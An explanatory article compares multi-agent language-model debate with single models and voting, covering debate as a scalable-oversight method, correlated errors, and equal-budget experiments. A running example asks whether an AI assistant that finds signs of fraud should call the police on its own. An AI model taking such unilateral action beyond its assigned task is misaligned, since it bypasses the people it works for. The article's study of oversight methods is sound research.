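# Does debate among several language models beat a single model, and how to compare them fairly

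## What is being compared

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several language models, or several copies of one, answer the same question, respond to one another's arguments and produce a single result. Researchers have worked on it since 2018, both to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check and to get better answers from existing models. They still disagree about whether it beats asking one model, and much of the dispute is about what to compare it with. Comparison is hardest for alignment questions, which ask how AI should behave, how people should govern it or what risks it brings, because these questions usually have no answer key (a set of known correct answers for scoring outputs).

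### Models, tokens and samples

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words; the *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters. At each step the model computes a probability for every candidate token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. One complete answer produced this way is called a sample. Asking again gives another sample, which may differ, and a small early difference can grow because each new token depends on the text before it.

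A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token a score. The program divides each score by the temperature, raises the number e to that power, and scales the results into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose an answer can begin only with "Yes" (score 2) or "No" (score 1). The program picks "Yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 it always takes the top-scoring token, so identical questions should get identical answers.

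Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI lab Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because computers round as they add, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. A server that handles many requests in one batch may add in a different order when the batch size changes. When the researchers made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same.

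Users of several leading commercial models can no longer choose the temperature. Google has deprecated the setting, and its models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward ignore it. For Claude Fable 5, Amazon's cloud service accepts only a value of 1.0 or none, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. That model also decides how much to reason before answering, so two samples may differ in cost as well as content.

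Anyone who compares one debate with one answer is comparing two random draws. Qian (2026) also points out in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that a model may change its answer simply because it is asked again, so a change during a debate may not be caused by the arguments.

### Two kinds of debate

Each participant in a debate is an agent, which is a model together with its instructions. A debate is same-model if all its agents run on one model and mixed-model otherwise. The roster is the set of models that take part.

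An example of a short alignment question is whether an AI assistant that finds signs of fraud while sorting a company's files should report them to the police on its own.

In a peer debate, the agents first answer separately. With three agents, one might answer yes, because delay gives the culprits time to destroy evidence. The second answers no, because the assistant may have misread the files and should tell the person who assigned the work. The third also answers no, and adds that the assistant should refuse any request to hide what it found. Each agent then receives the others' answers and an instruction to update its own. The first agent switches to no, citing the risk of a misreading, and the second adopts the third's point about refusing to hide evidence. The exchange, meaning the part of a debate in which agents read and respond to one another, made the group unanimous and the answer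 fuller, but it did not change the verdict, since a vote beforehand would have given no by two to one.

This procedure goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They mostly used three copies of one ChatGPT model and two rounds of debate, to limit computing expense. They aimed to improve reasoning and reduce false statements on tasks such as arithmetic, chess moves and short biographies. They compared the process to a student solving an exam problem in two ways, who becomes more confident if the answers agree and rechecks the assumptions behind each if they differ. They also hoped that debate would do more than select an answer one agent already had, since agents that all started out wrong might find the right answer by criticising one another's reasoning.

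In a judged debate, two agents argue opposite sides and a separate judge decides. On the fraud question, a proponent argues that the assistant should call the police because waiting lets the culprits delete the evidence. The opponent replies that the assistant can keep a copy. The proponent objects that the person who assigned the work can delete the copy too. The opponent answers that this person couldn't delete a copy sent to the company's outside auditor. The judge may have no settled view on whether an AI should call the police, but can probably tell whether the auditor's copy would be safe.

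*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this format as a training method. Developers often train models on people's judgements of their output, but that fails when a task is too complicated for a person to judge. In the proposed game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and both learn by playing against copies of themselves. The judge hears only one line of argument from the tree of possible points and counterpoints, but if both sides play as well as possible, that line is evidence about the rest. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can count the final score without understanding the moves. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to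 refute a lie", which they treat as something to test.

In the original debate game, each agent chooses its own answer, and the two may agree. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, which guarantees disagreement but makes one agent defend an answer it would not have given.

Qian calls these two purposes debate for answer generation and debate for oversight, and they need different tests. A peer debate succeeds if the final answer is better than the one the models would have given without it, while a judged debate succeeds if a judge who could not have settled the question alone reaches the right verdict more often. The two purposes also differ in when debate is used. In Irving and colleagues' scheme, the agent can answer without a debate after training, whereas Du and colleagues do not change the model and hold a debate for every question.

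A method for producing answers can look like a judged debate. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Multi-Persona, in which an "angel" argues for an answer, a "devil" argues against it and a third agent chooses.

### Pooling answers without a debate

Answers can also be pooled without any exchange between models. Sample-and-vote draws several independent answers and takes the most common one. When all the answers come from one model, researchers call it self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which drew up to 40 samples for each question. The reasoning, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that different correct lines of thought lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The right answer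 can therefore win without a majority, for example when four samples out of ten agree on it and the other six give six different numbers.

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so they cannot be put to a vote. Instead, a synthesiser, which is a model that merges several texts into one answer, can combine them. ICLR Blogposts' *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, a review of debate methods, mentions a summarising agent of this kind for tasks such as writing code, where a majority vote fails. On the fraud question, a vote can settle yes or no, but a person or a model has to combine the reasons and conditions. The synthesiser writes the final answer, so it can improve the material or lose the best part of it.

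### Four changes at once

Replacing a single answer from one model with a debate among different models changes four things at once: the amount of computation, the number of models, whether models respond to each other, and the instructions. Any of these changes could improve the result on its own.

Computation is the easiest to overlook, because its size depends on how one counts. Suppose three agents answer once and revise once, at 300 tokens per answer, and each agent reads all three first answers before revising. They generate six answers, where a single query generates one. They read and write 4,500 tokens in total, fifteen times the 300 of a single query. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the debate costs nearly eight times as much (leaving out the question, the instructions and any hidden reasoning). An equal budget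 means that both sides may use the same amount of computation, by a stated measure. Here the single model would get six answers if the measure is answers generated, fifteen if it is tokens, and about eight if it is price.

Adding different models brings in different training and perhaps different knowledge. How much this helps depends on error correlation, the tendency of models to be wrong on the same questions or to give the same wrong answer. If three models share a misconception, consulting all three won't correct it. Adding models can also help simply because one of them is better than the model that answered alone.

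The exchange can help when an agent spots a mistake in another's reasoning, and hurt when an agent gives up a correct answer because the others disagree. It is the defining ingredient of debate, but it is easy to credit it with gains that come from the other three ingredients, including any that a plain vote over several answers would have produced. Qian distinguishes the roster from the exchange using two methods that merge texts. Mixture-of-Agents merges the outputs of different models over successive rounds, while Self-MoA merges repeated outputs of one strong model. Comparing the two changes the roster but keeps the merging.

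Instructions also differ between a debate and a single model, often without anyone treating them as part of the experiment. An agent in a peer debate is asked to reconsider its answer and may be given a character to play, while a model answering alone may get only the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate a model that receives just the problem from one that is also told "Let's think step by step", and treat sample-and-vote as a further baseline. Asking a single model to look for objections and then revise gives it much of what a debate's instructions provide. Separating the effects of the four ingredients requires extra experimental arms that each change one ingredient and keep the rest fixed.

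### What "a single model" can mean

The term "a single model" is as vague as "debate", because it doesn't specify which model, how many answers it gives or what it is told to do. Suppose three models, A, B and C, average 72, 66 and 60 out of 100 when each works alone and gives one answer per question, and a debate among the three averages 74.

| What "a single model" means | Its score | The debate is |
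|---|---|---|
| One answer from the average member of the roster | 66 | 8 points ahead |
| One answer from the best member, A | 72 | 2 points ahead |
| A playing both sides and then deciding | 73 | 1 point ahead |
| One answer from A, after an instruction to weigh objections | 74 | level |
| Six answers from A, combined | 76 | 2 points behind |

The debate is the same in every row. Without making an arithmetic mistake, someone could report a large gain from the top row or conclude from the bottom row that debate is a waste of money.

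Each row is useful for a different practical question. The average member is the right comparison for a user who has three models and doesn't know which is best, while a user who does know will care about A. For a user who can pay for six answers, the fair comparison is six answers from A, combined by vote where the answers allow it and by a synthesiser where they don't. When A writes the case for each side itself and then decides, some of the argument remains but the other models are gone, so this row helps test whether the debate needed a mix of models.

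If a researcher picks the best member after seeing the scores, part of its lead will be luck, so the choice has to be based on other questions. A stricter test compares the debate with whichever model did best on each separate question. No user could choose this way, since it takes hindsight, but the test shows how well a perfect chooser could have done with the same answers.

The distinction between one model and several is even less clear when all the debaters are copies of the same model. Du and colleagues compared one copy of a model with several copies of it, so both sides arguably used a single model. The two sides differed in how many answers they produced, whether the copies saw each other's answers, and what instructions they received. Whatever baseline a researcher chooses, both methods should answer the same questions, and the researcher should calculate the difference in score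 on each one. This paired comparison prevents one method from scoring higher because it got easier questions.

### Why alignment questions are harder to score

Du and colleagues included arithmetic problems of the form 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27 among their tasks. The answer is 246, and a few lines of code can mark a thousand such answers without dispute. The fraud question has no comparable check, because two careful people may disagree about whether the assistant should call the police. Two answers of no may also differ greatly in quality, because one addresses the danger of a false accusation and the other includes only the general point that AI should be cautious.

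A person or an AI judge, a language model that scores or ranks outputs, has to rate the answers. This rater measures how well a method works, whereas the judge in a judged debate gives a verdict that is part of the method itself. Raters can respond to length, polish or confidence as well as substance. A text assembled from several drafts may well have more of all three, so it could get a higher rating without being a better answer.

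The lack of an answer key also weakens the methods. Sample-and-vote relies on wrong answers varying while correct answers agree. On a question of values, the most common answer may only be the opinion that training made most common, and more samples will not show whether it is. Peer debate is weakened too, because, as Qian observes, a flawed argument about a question with a known answer can be checked against that answer, whereas on an open-ended question any agreement has to come from the exchange itself. Three agents that converge on "no" may have found the better view, or may have agreed without good reason.

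Some alignment questions have parts with checkable answers. For example, we can look up whether the law requires a company to report fraud, and a response that gets this wrong is worse for it. But the law doesn't settle whether an AI assistant should act on its own. Judged debate was meant for questions like this, where nobody can look up the answer. To test whether its verdicts are right, however, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't.

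## What voting and debate can add in principle

The case for pooling answers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who worked out in 1785 how often a majority is right. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is right 78.4% of the time, 8.4 percentage points more than any one voter. With five such voters, the figure is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as more join. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If each of three voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

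Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that if independent voters are each more likely to choose the right answer than any other, a large enough group will almost certainly choose it. Their guarantee is weak for the small groups people use in practice. If N voters are each right with probability p, and p is above one half, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For five voters who are each right 70% of the time, this guarantees only a 33% chance that the majority is right, while the actual chance is 83.7%.

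Even when voters' errors are independent, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, 3.2 points less than the best voter alone. The two weaker voters outvote the strong one when it is wrong and they are both right, on 4.9% of questions (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7). They also outvote it when it is right and they are both wrong, on 8.1% of questions (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). Adding two 70% voters to a stronger one improves accuracy only if the stronger one is right less than about 84.5% of the time. A user who knows that one model is far better than the others would do better to use that model alone or give its vote more weight.

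### Shared errors

Language models do not make independent errors. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time, but always give identical answers on half of the questions. A majority vote is then right 70% of the time on that half and 78.4% of the time on the other half, where their errors are independent. Overall, it is right 74.2% of the time, so voting adds half as much as it would if all errors were independent.

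*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this loss. N correlated voters are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ measures how strongly two voters' choices are correlated, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. In the example ρ is 0.5, so three voters are worth 1.5. Fifteen would be worth less than 1.9, and no number would be worth more than two. The paper uses the formula in an upper limit on the vote's error rate, so it indicates how quickly extra voters stop helping but doesn't predict a score.

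Repeated samples from one model share errors too, because some questions are harder for that model than others. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on 60% of the yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy would be 70%, and a majority vote over three samples would raise that only to 72.4%. With a very large number of samples, accuracy would fall to 60%, because the vote would nearly always be right on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones. Voting over more samples corrects occasional mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than not.

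Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. AI judges also tend to overrate models that make the same mistakes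 as they do.

Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong options are plausible to anyone. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. Both causes affect a vote in the same way, because a wrong answer wins if enough models choose it.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that requires judgement. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with the researchers' own ratings. The models tended to rate the same cases too high or too low, and their errors typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because one odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

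*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 four-option questions to fifteen newer models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and the average was about 0.75. A vote among all fifteen scored 0.843, which was much better than the average and would have placed fifth among the individual models. Fifteen independent voters with that average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, so unequal ability cannot explain the vote's lower score. Shared errors can explain it, since the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

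At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer and that no unsupervised way of pooling the models' answers recovers it. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Four or more models were right on 91% of the questions, which is better evidence of unused knowledge. On about 7% of the questions, then, at least four models chose the right answer but it lost the vote.

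### Choosing a more varied roster

Which company made a model is a poor guide to the mistakes it makes, so mixing models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Accurate models will give similar answers partly because they are right on the same questions, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that Opus and Gemini share mistakes.

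*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a change of model family directly, on 300 claims with fixed evidence. In its procedure, some models propose quotations for or against a claim, an auditor model judges each quotation, and a program derives a verdict or abstains. The proposers ran on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. When the auditor ran on the same model, 79% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 77% when it ran on a somewhat larger model from Google's Gemma family. The change also did not make the verdicts more independent of the errors that the Qwen model made when judging alone. The test changed only one role in one procedure, and every model read the same evidence, which could mislead models of any family.

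In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose rosters by measuring how differently models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran a file-compression program on pairs of answers, because two texts that share patterns compress better together than apart. They then subtracted the similarity that remained after shuffling the texts, which left similarity in order and structure. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks, but the link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared errors.

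They also used the measure to pick rosters of five. By majority vote, these rosters got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong and 72.4 right. Other rosters of similar ability got 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right. The remaining questions produced no majority. Choosing a roster this way therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten, which is a useful gain for a method that needs no answer key. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the roster beats its best member, or whether a debate among its members would beat their vote.

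### Why an exchange may add nothing

The voters discussed so far have not read each other's answers. In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model of debate, where agents do read them, the exchange does not change each agent's expected chance of being right.

We can picture each agent as holding an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The share of balls of a given colour is both the agent's belief in that answer and its chance of giving it. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the ball counts, and then draws an answer from those probabilities. Overall, this gives each answer the same chance as picking a ball at random.) All agents answer at the same time. Each agent then reads all the answers, including its own, and for each answer it reads, adds one ball of the matching colour to its urn before the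 next round.

Suppose three copies of one model each start with an urn containing six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each copy is right 60% of the time. After one round, each urn holds thirteen balls.

| Right answers among the three | How often this happens | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
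| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |

The average new belief, weighted by how often each row occurs, is exactly 60%, the same as before. Agents who are right 60% of the time add 60% right balls on average, which matches the proportion already in the urn and so doesn't change it. Such a sequence is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example. The belief will move in any single debate, but on average it gets no closer to the truth.

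The theorem is about each agent's belief, so the accuracy of the group's vote has to be calculated separately. In the example, the vote is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.6% after it. After the exchange, the three agents' beliefs rise and fall together, and an unlucky round lowers the vote's accuracy more than an equally lucky one raises it.

The result requires that the average belief of the agents an agent reads equal its own. This holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail when each agent reads only some of the others, because their urns then fill differently. When different models all read one another and start with equally full urns, their individual beliefs change, but the group's average belief does not change in expectation. For example, if one agent again starts at 90% and two at 70%, with ten balls each, one round lowers the strong agent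 to 86.9% on average and raises the other two to 71.5%, while the group's average remains 76.7%.

### Results on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. These covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two texts. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote over the first answers 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote used five answers per question, and the best debates used fifteen.

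Debate beat voting on some benchmarks. With Qwen, the best debates scored two to three points higher on medicine and common sense. With Llama, debate scored up to four points higher on choosing between two texts, the benchmark closest to alignment questions. But every score on that benchmark was between 44% and 54%, and each question had two options, so neither method did much better than guessing.

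The accuracy of individual agents also changed on some tasks. Over five rounds, the Qwen agents' average fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and rose by one point on common sense. On arithmetic, Qwen averaged 81% when it answered alone, but the round-by-round record begins at 54%, presumably because the record starts after the first exchange. Real exchanges can therefore lower accuracy in ways the urn account does not predict.

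The ranking of debate and voting reversed when Choi and colleagues changed how they collected final answers to school mathematics problems. When they extracted answers with Du and colleagues' method, debate scored 75% and voting 67%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%. Some of the gains earlier researchers credited to debate may have come from errors in extracting correct answers.

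Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate towards correct answers. With Qwen, freezing every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it raised the average score of a five-round debate from about 71% to 83%. This requires the answer key, so it only indicates how much debate could add if agents never abandoned a correct answer. They also tried rules that need no key, such as letting an agent keep an answer that matched the majority. These reached about 76%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

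### What would make an exchange help

In the urn account, every answer adds one ball, whatever reasons come with it. This leaves out the effect of those reasons, which is what debate is supposed to contribute. An agent in this model that reads two answers of "no" and one of "yes" responds only to the count, even if the "yes" comes with a flawless proof.

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that agents ignore the quality of arguments. In their version, an agent also adds balls based on its own assessment of what it has read, which they call private critique. The critique helps if it puts more balls on the right answer than the agent's existing belief would. Suppose each agent in the example adds two balls for its critique. If an average of 1.2 go to the right answer, which is 60%, the expected belief stays at 60%. If 1.6 do, it rises to 62.7%. If agents find the wrong arguments more convincing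 and fewer than 1.2 do, it falls.

Even a lasting advantage brings diminishing gains, because each new ball changes the mix less as the urn fills. The agents also read increasingly similar material, so their answers become more correlated and the final vote becomes less effective. Liu and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve performance in early rounds, after which performance stalls or declines. Results on three of their four sets of competition mathematics problems followed this pattern.

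They also trained models to judge between conflicting solutions. Across the four sets, one round of debate changed the scores of three models trained only to solve problems alone by +0.8, +0.1 and −0.6 points, compared with a vote over their first answers. After the best-performing version of the training, the gains were 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points. This is good evidence that critique can be improved and that better critique makes debate more useful. But the training rewarded answers that a program could check, so it can't be applied directly to questions about how AI should behave.

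In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all answers count equally. Agents state how confident they are, and more confident answers add more to the urn. Suppose that in the example right answers add 0.8 of a ball and wrong ones 0.5. The expected belief then rises from 60% to 61.7% in one round. If the two weights are swapped, it falls to 58.3%. Weighting by confidence therefore helps only if agents tend to be more confident when they are right, and Zhu and colleagues note that language models are often confident when wrong. They therefore trained the models to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence of others. The trained debaters beat a majority vote on nearly every benchmark, usually by one to three points and by as much as six. To separate the effect of confidence from that of extra training, they also trained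 agents only to pick the best answer from a group. The agents that used confidence did better on most benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues also propose drawing ten samples and starting the debate with the five that differ most. This raised the share of questions on which at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But choosing the most varied answers can also remove a correct majority. If six of ten samples are right and the other four are wrong in different ways, the most varied five contain one right answer and four wrong ones. The debate then succeeds only if the other agents recognise the right answer. On a broad test of general knowledge, this starting method alone scored about two points below the ordinary vote with both models. It also draws twice as many first answers, so a vote over ten samples would be a fairer comparison than a vote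 over five.

Hu and colleagues (2025) allow agents to start with unequal knowledge. They treat each response as evidence about a hidden concept that determines the right answer, and agents weigh it by how well it fits each possible concept. Suppose an agent begins undecided between a right and a wrong concept. Two responses each fit the wrong concept 1.5 times better, and a third fits the right concept five times better. A vote would favor the wrong answer two to one, but the agent multiplies the strengths on each side, gets odds of 5 to 2.25 for the right concept, and so believes it with 69% probability. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents Hu and colleagues' theorems alongside those of Choi and colleagues.

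Hu and colleagues prove that if at least one agent's first response fits the true concept better than any other concept, the expected accuracy of the next round is higher than it would be without such a response. They also prove that debate beats the initial vote under further conditions. Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. Agents must be able to see how strongly a response supports the truth, which is close to assuming they can tell good arguments from bad ones. Hu and colleagues also treat responses as separate pieces of evidence, so a misconception shared by three copies of a model would count three times.

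Yoa and colleagues argue that the two sets of theorems are compatible, because debate is neutral among identical agents that only count answers but helps when one agent has a strong answer that the others lack. They therefore have one model answer first and bring in others only when it seems unsure. Their proof that this improves accuracy assumes that seeing a strong correct answer makes the first model more likely to be right. The proof does not apply if models are often talked out of correct answers or fail to recognise them.

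### From votes to free text

Condorcet's arithmetic and the urn model apply only when answers can match, so on the fraud question they cover only the yes-or-no part of the answer. Choi and colleagues suggest extending their account by grouping texts with similar meanings and treating each group as one answer. Their only test on free text used summaries of 30 news articles. Measured by word overlap with a reference summary, the best single agent scored 0.276, and the best agent after one, two and three rounds of debate scored 0.269, 0.277 and 0.283. These scores fit the idea that debate changes little, but the evidence is thin because there was no vote to compare with and word overlap is a crude measure of quality.

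Multiple-choice results may also overstate how well models do when they have to write their answers. In the Colombian test, the best model scored 0.905 on multiple choice, but no model scored above 0.451 for the factual correctness of its free-text answers. The two scales differ, since the free-text score measures agreement with an expert's answer. Still, a vote among several options is not equivalent to a set of written opinions from the same models.

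Merging answers with a synthesiser can help where voting would hurt, and it needs neither an exchange between models nor different models. Suppose a good answer to the fraud question should mention that the assistant may have misread the files, and each of three independent answers mentions this 40% of the time. The merged answer includes the warning 78.4% of the time if the synthesiser keeps every point it finds, but 35.2% of the time if it keeps only points that most of the answers make. Keeping every point also lets a false claim that appears in 10% of answers into 27.1% of merged answers. The synthesiser therefore has to separate good points from bad ones, an ability that Liu and colleagues call private critique.

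Only experiments can settle whether models have that ability on alignment questions. Liu and colleagues define the advantage of critique by how much belief it moves to the correct answer, which must be known to measure this. Experimenters therefore need a substitute on alignment questions, such as whether an exchange moves answers towards those that careful raters prefer.

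## Experiments with copies of one model at equal budget

When all agents are copies of one model, a debate and a vote draw on the same knowledge. If both also get the same budget and the questions have an answer key, any difference in score comes from the exchange between agents and its accompanying instructions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a few months after Du and colleagues published their debate method. They used Du and colleagues' prompts with three copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They ran all 1,319 problems in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, while Du and colleagues had tested 100.

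| Answers generated | Debate | Sample-and-vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%. Debate narrowly beat a vote over three answers, one per agent, which is the comparison Du and colleagues had made. But debate generated six answers, and a vote over six was more accurate than debate. A second revision did not improve debate's accuracy, while three more samples raised the vote's accuracy by almost three points. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is mostly another way of pooling samples, in which the final answer is chosen by a model rather than by counting votes.

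### Equal reasoning tokens

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a count of answers misses most of their work. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead capped thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. Their multi-hop questions require several linked facts, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. In their debate, two copies answer, each criticises the other's answer and offers an improved one, and a final call picks between the two. They tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on two sets of questions. Average accuracy was:

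| Cap on thinking tokens | One model, one pass | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

With a cap of 100 tokens, neither method has room for useful reasoning. At larger caps the single pass scores higher, though its lead nearly disappears at the largest. But models don't always use all the tokens they are allowed. With a cap of 10,000, Qwen used about 1,300 tokens on one set when it worked alone and about 4,100 when it debated, yet scored higher alone (26.3% against 24.0%).

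However, the experiment is a weak test of whether exchanging arguments helps. The debaters were told to reason in private and output only a final answer, so each critic saw the other's conclusion without the argument for it. The experiment also didn't include an arm that sampled independent answers and took a vote. In the closest arm, a judge model chose among independent answers.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single model to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model has in front of it, including its own reasoning, and M the messages that agents pass on. Agents write M from C, so M cannot carry more information about Y than C does:

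I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The data processing inequality implies that the best possible guess from C is wrong no more often than the best possible guess from the messages M, because anyone who has C could write the messages and guess from them.

The inequality applies to ideal guessers, and real models are far from ideal. The answers in a vote also derive from C, so by the same argument voting should have no advantage over one model, yet it raised GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 88.2%. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but working out the answer is difficult. Extra attempts help with that even though they add no information.

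Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with a single model in two situations: when the team gets extra computation that the budget doesn't count, and when the single model makes poor use of a long or noisy context. In the second situation, the model is working from a damaged copy of C, and the inequality doesn't determine whether that copy or the messages are more informative. To test this, they damaged Qwen's reasoning text before it gave its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single pass stayed ahead. When they replaced 70%, a team that worked through the question in planned steps did clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead at the heaviest level. They ran this test only with the step-by-step team, so it is a conjecture that debate would also catch up.

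### Taking away the other agents' answers

Agents in a debate see other agents' arguments, but they also get a second chance to answer and a longer prompt. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used two controls to separate these effects. They ran teams of ten copies, and each copy answered, revised its answer twice and then voted.

In the first control, isolated self-correction, each agent sees its own earlier answer and is told to revise it, but sees nothing from the other agents. If debate does no better than this, its gains come from revising and voting. In the noise control, each agent reads other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. If debate does no better than this, agents are not benefiting from arguments about the question. The unrelated reasoning consists of coherent solutions, so it may still help agents, for example by showing them a way to set out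 arithmetic.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Questions and model | One answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
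|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows and below the noise condition in five, and it used more than twice as many tokens as self-correction. Qwen's debate on GSM-Hard scored 33 points higher than a single answer, but agents could get that entire gain without reading one another's answers, so comparing debate only with a single answer would have wrongly credited debate with the gain.

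Self-correction did surprisingly well, given that Huang and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 got slightly worse at school mathematics when it reviewed its own work. Voting explains only part of the gain. On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of problems, so no vote over those answers could have reached 61%. The rest of the gain probably arose because the first prompt asked for at most four lines of reasoning. One Qwen agent that was allowed longer reasoning and told to check its work scored 43.5%. Huang and colleagues had warned that revision looks better than it is when the first prompt is poor. When they improved the first prompt in a writing task, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

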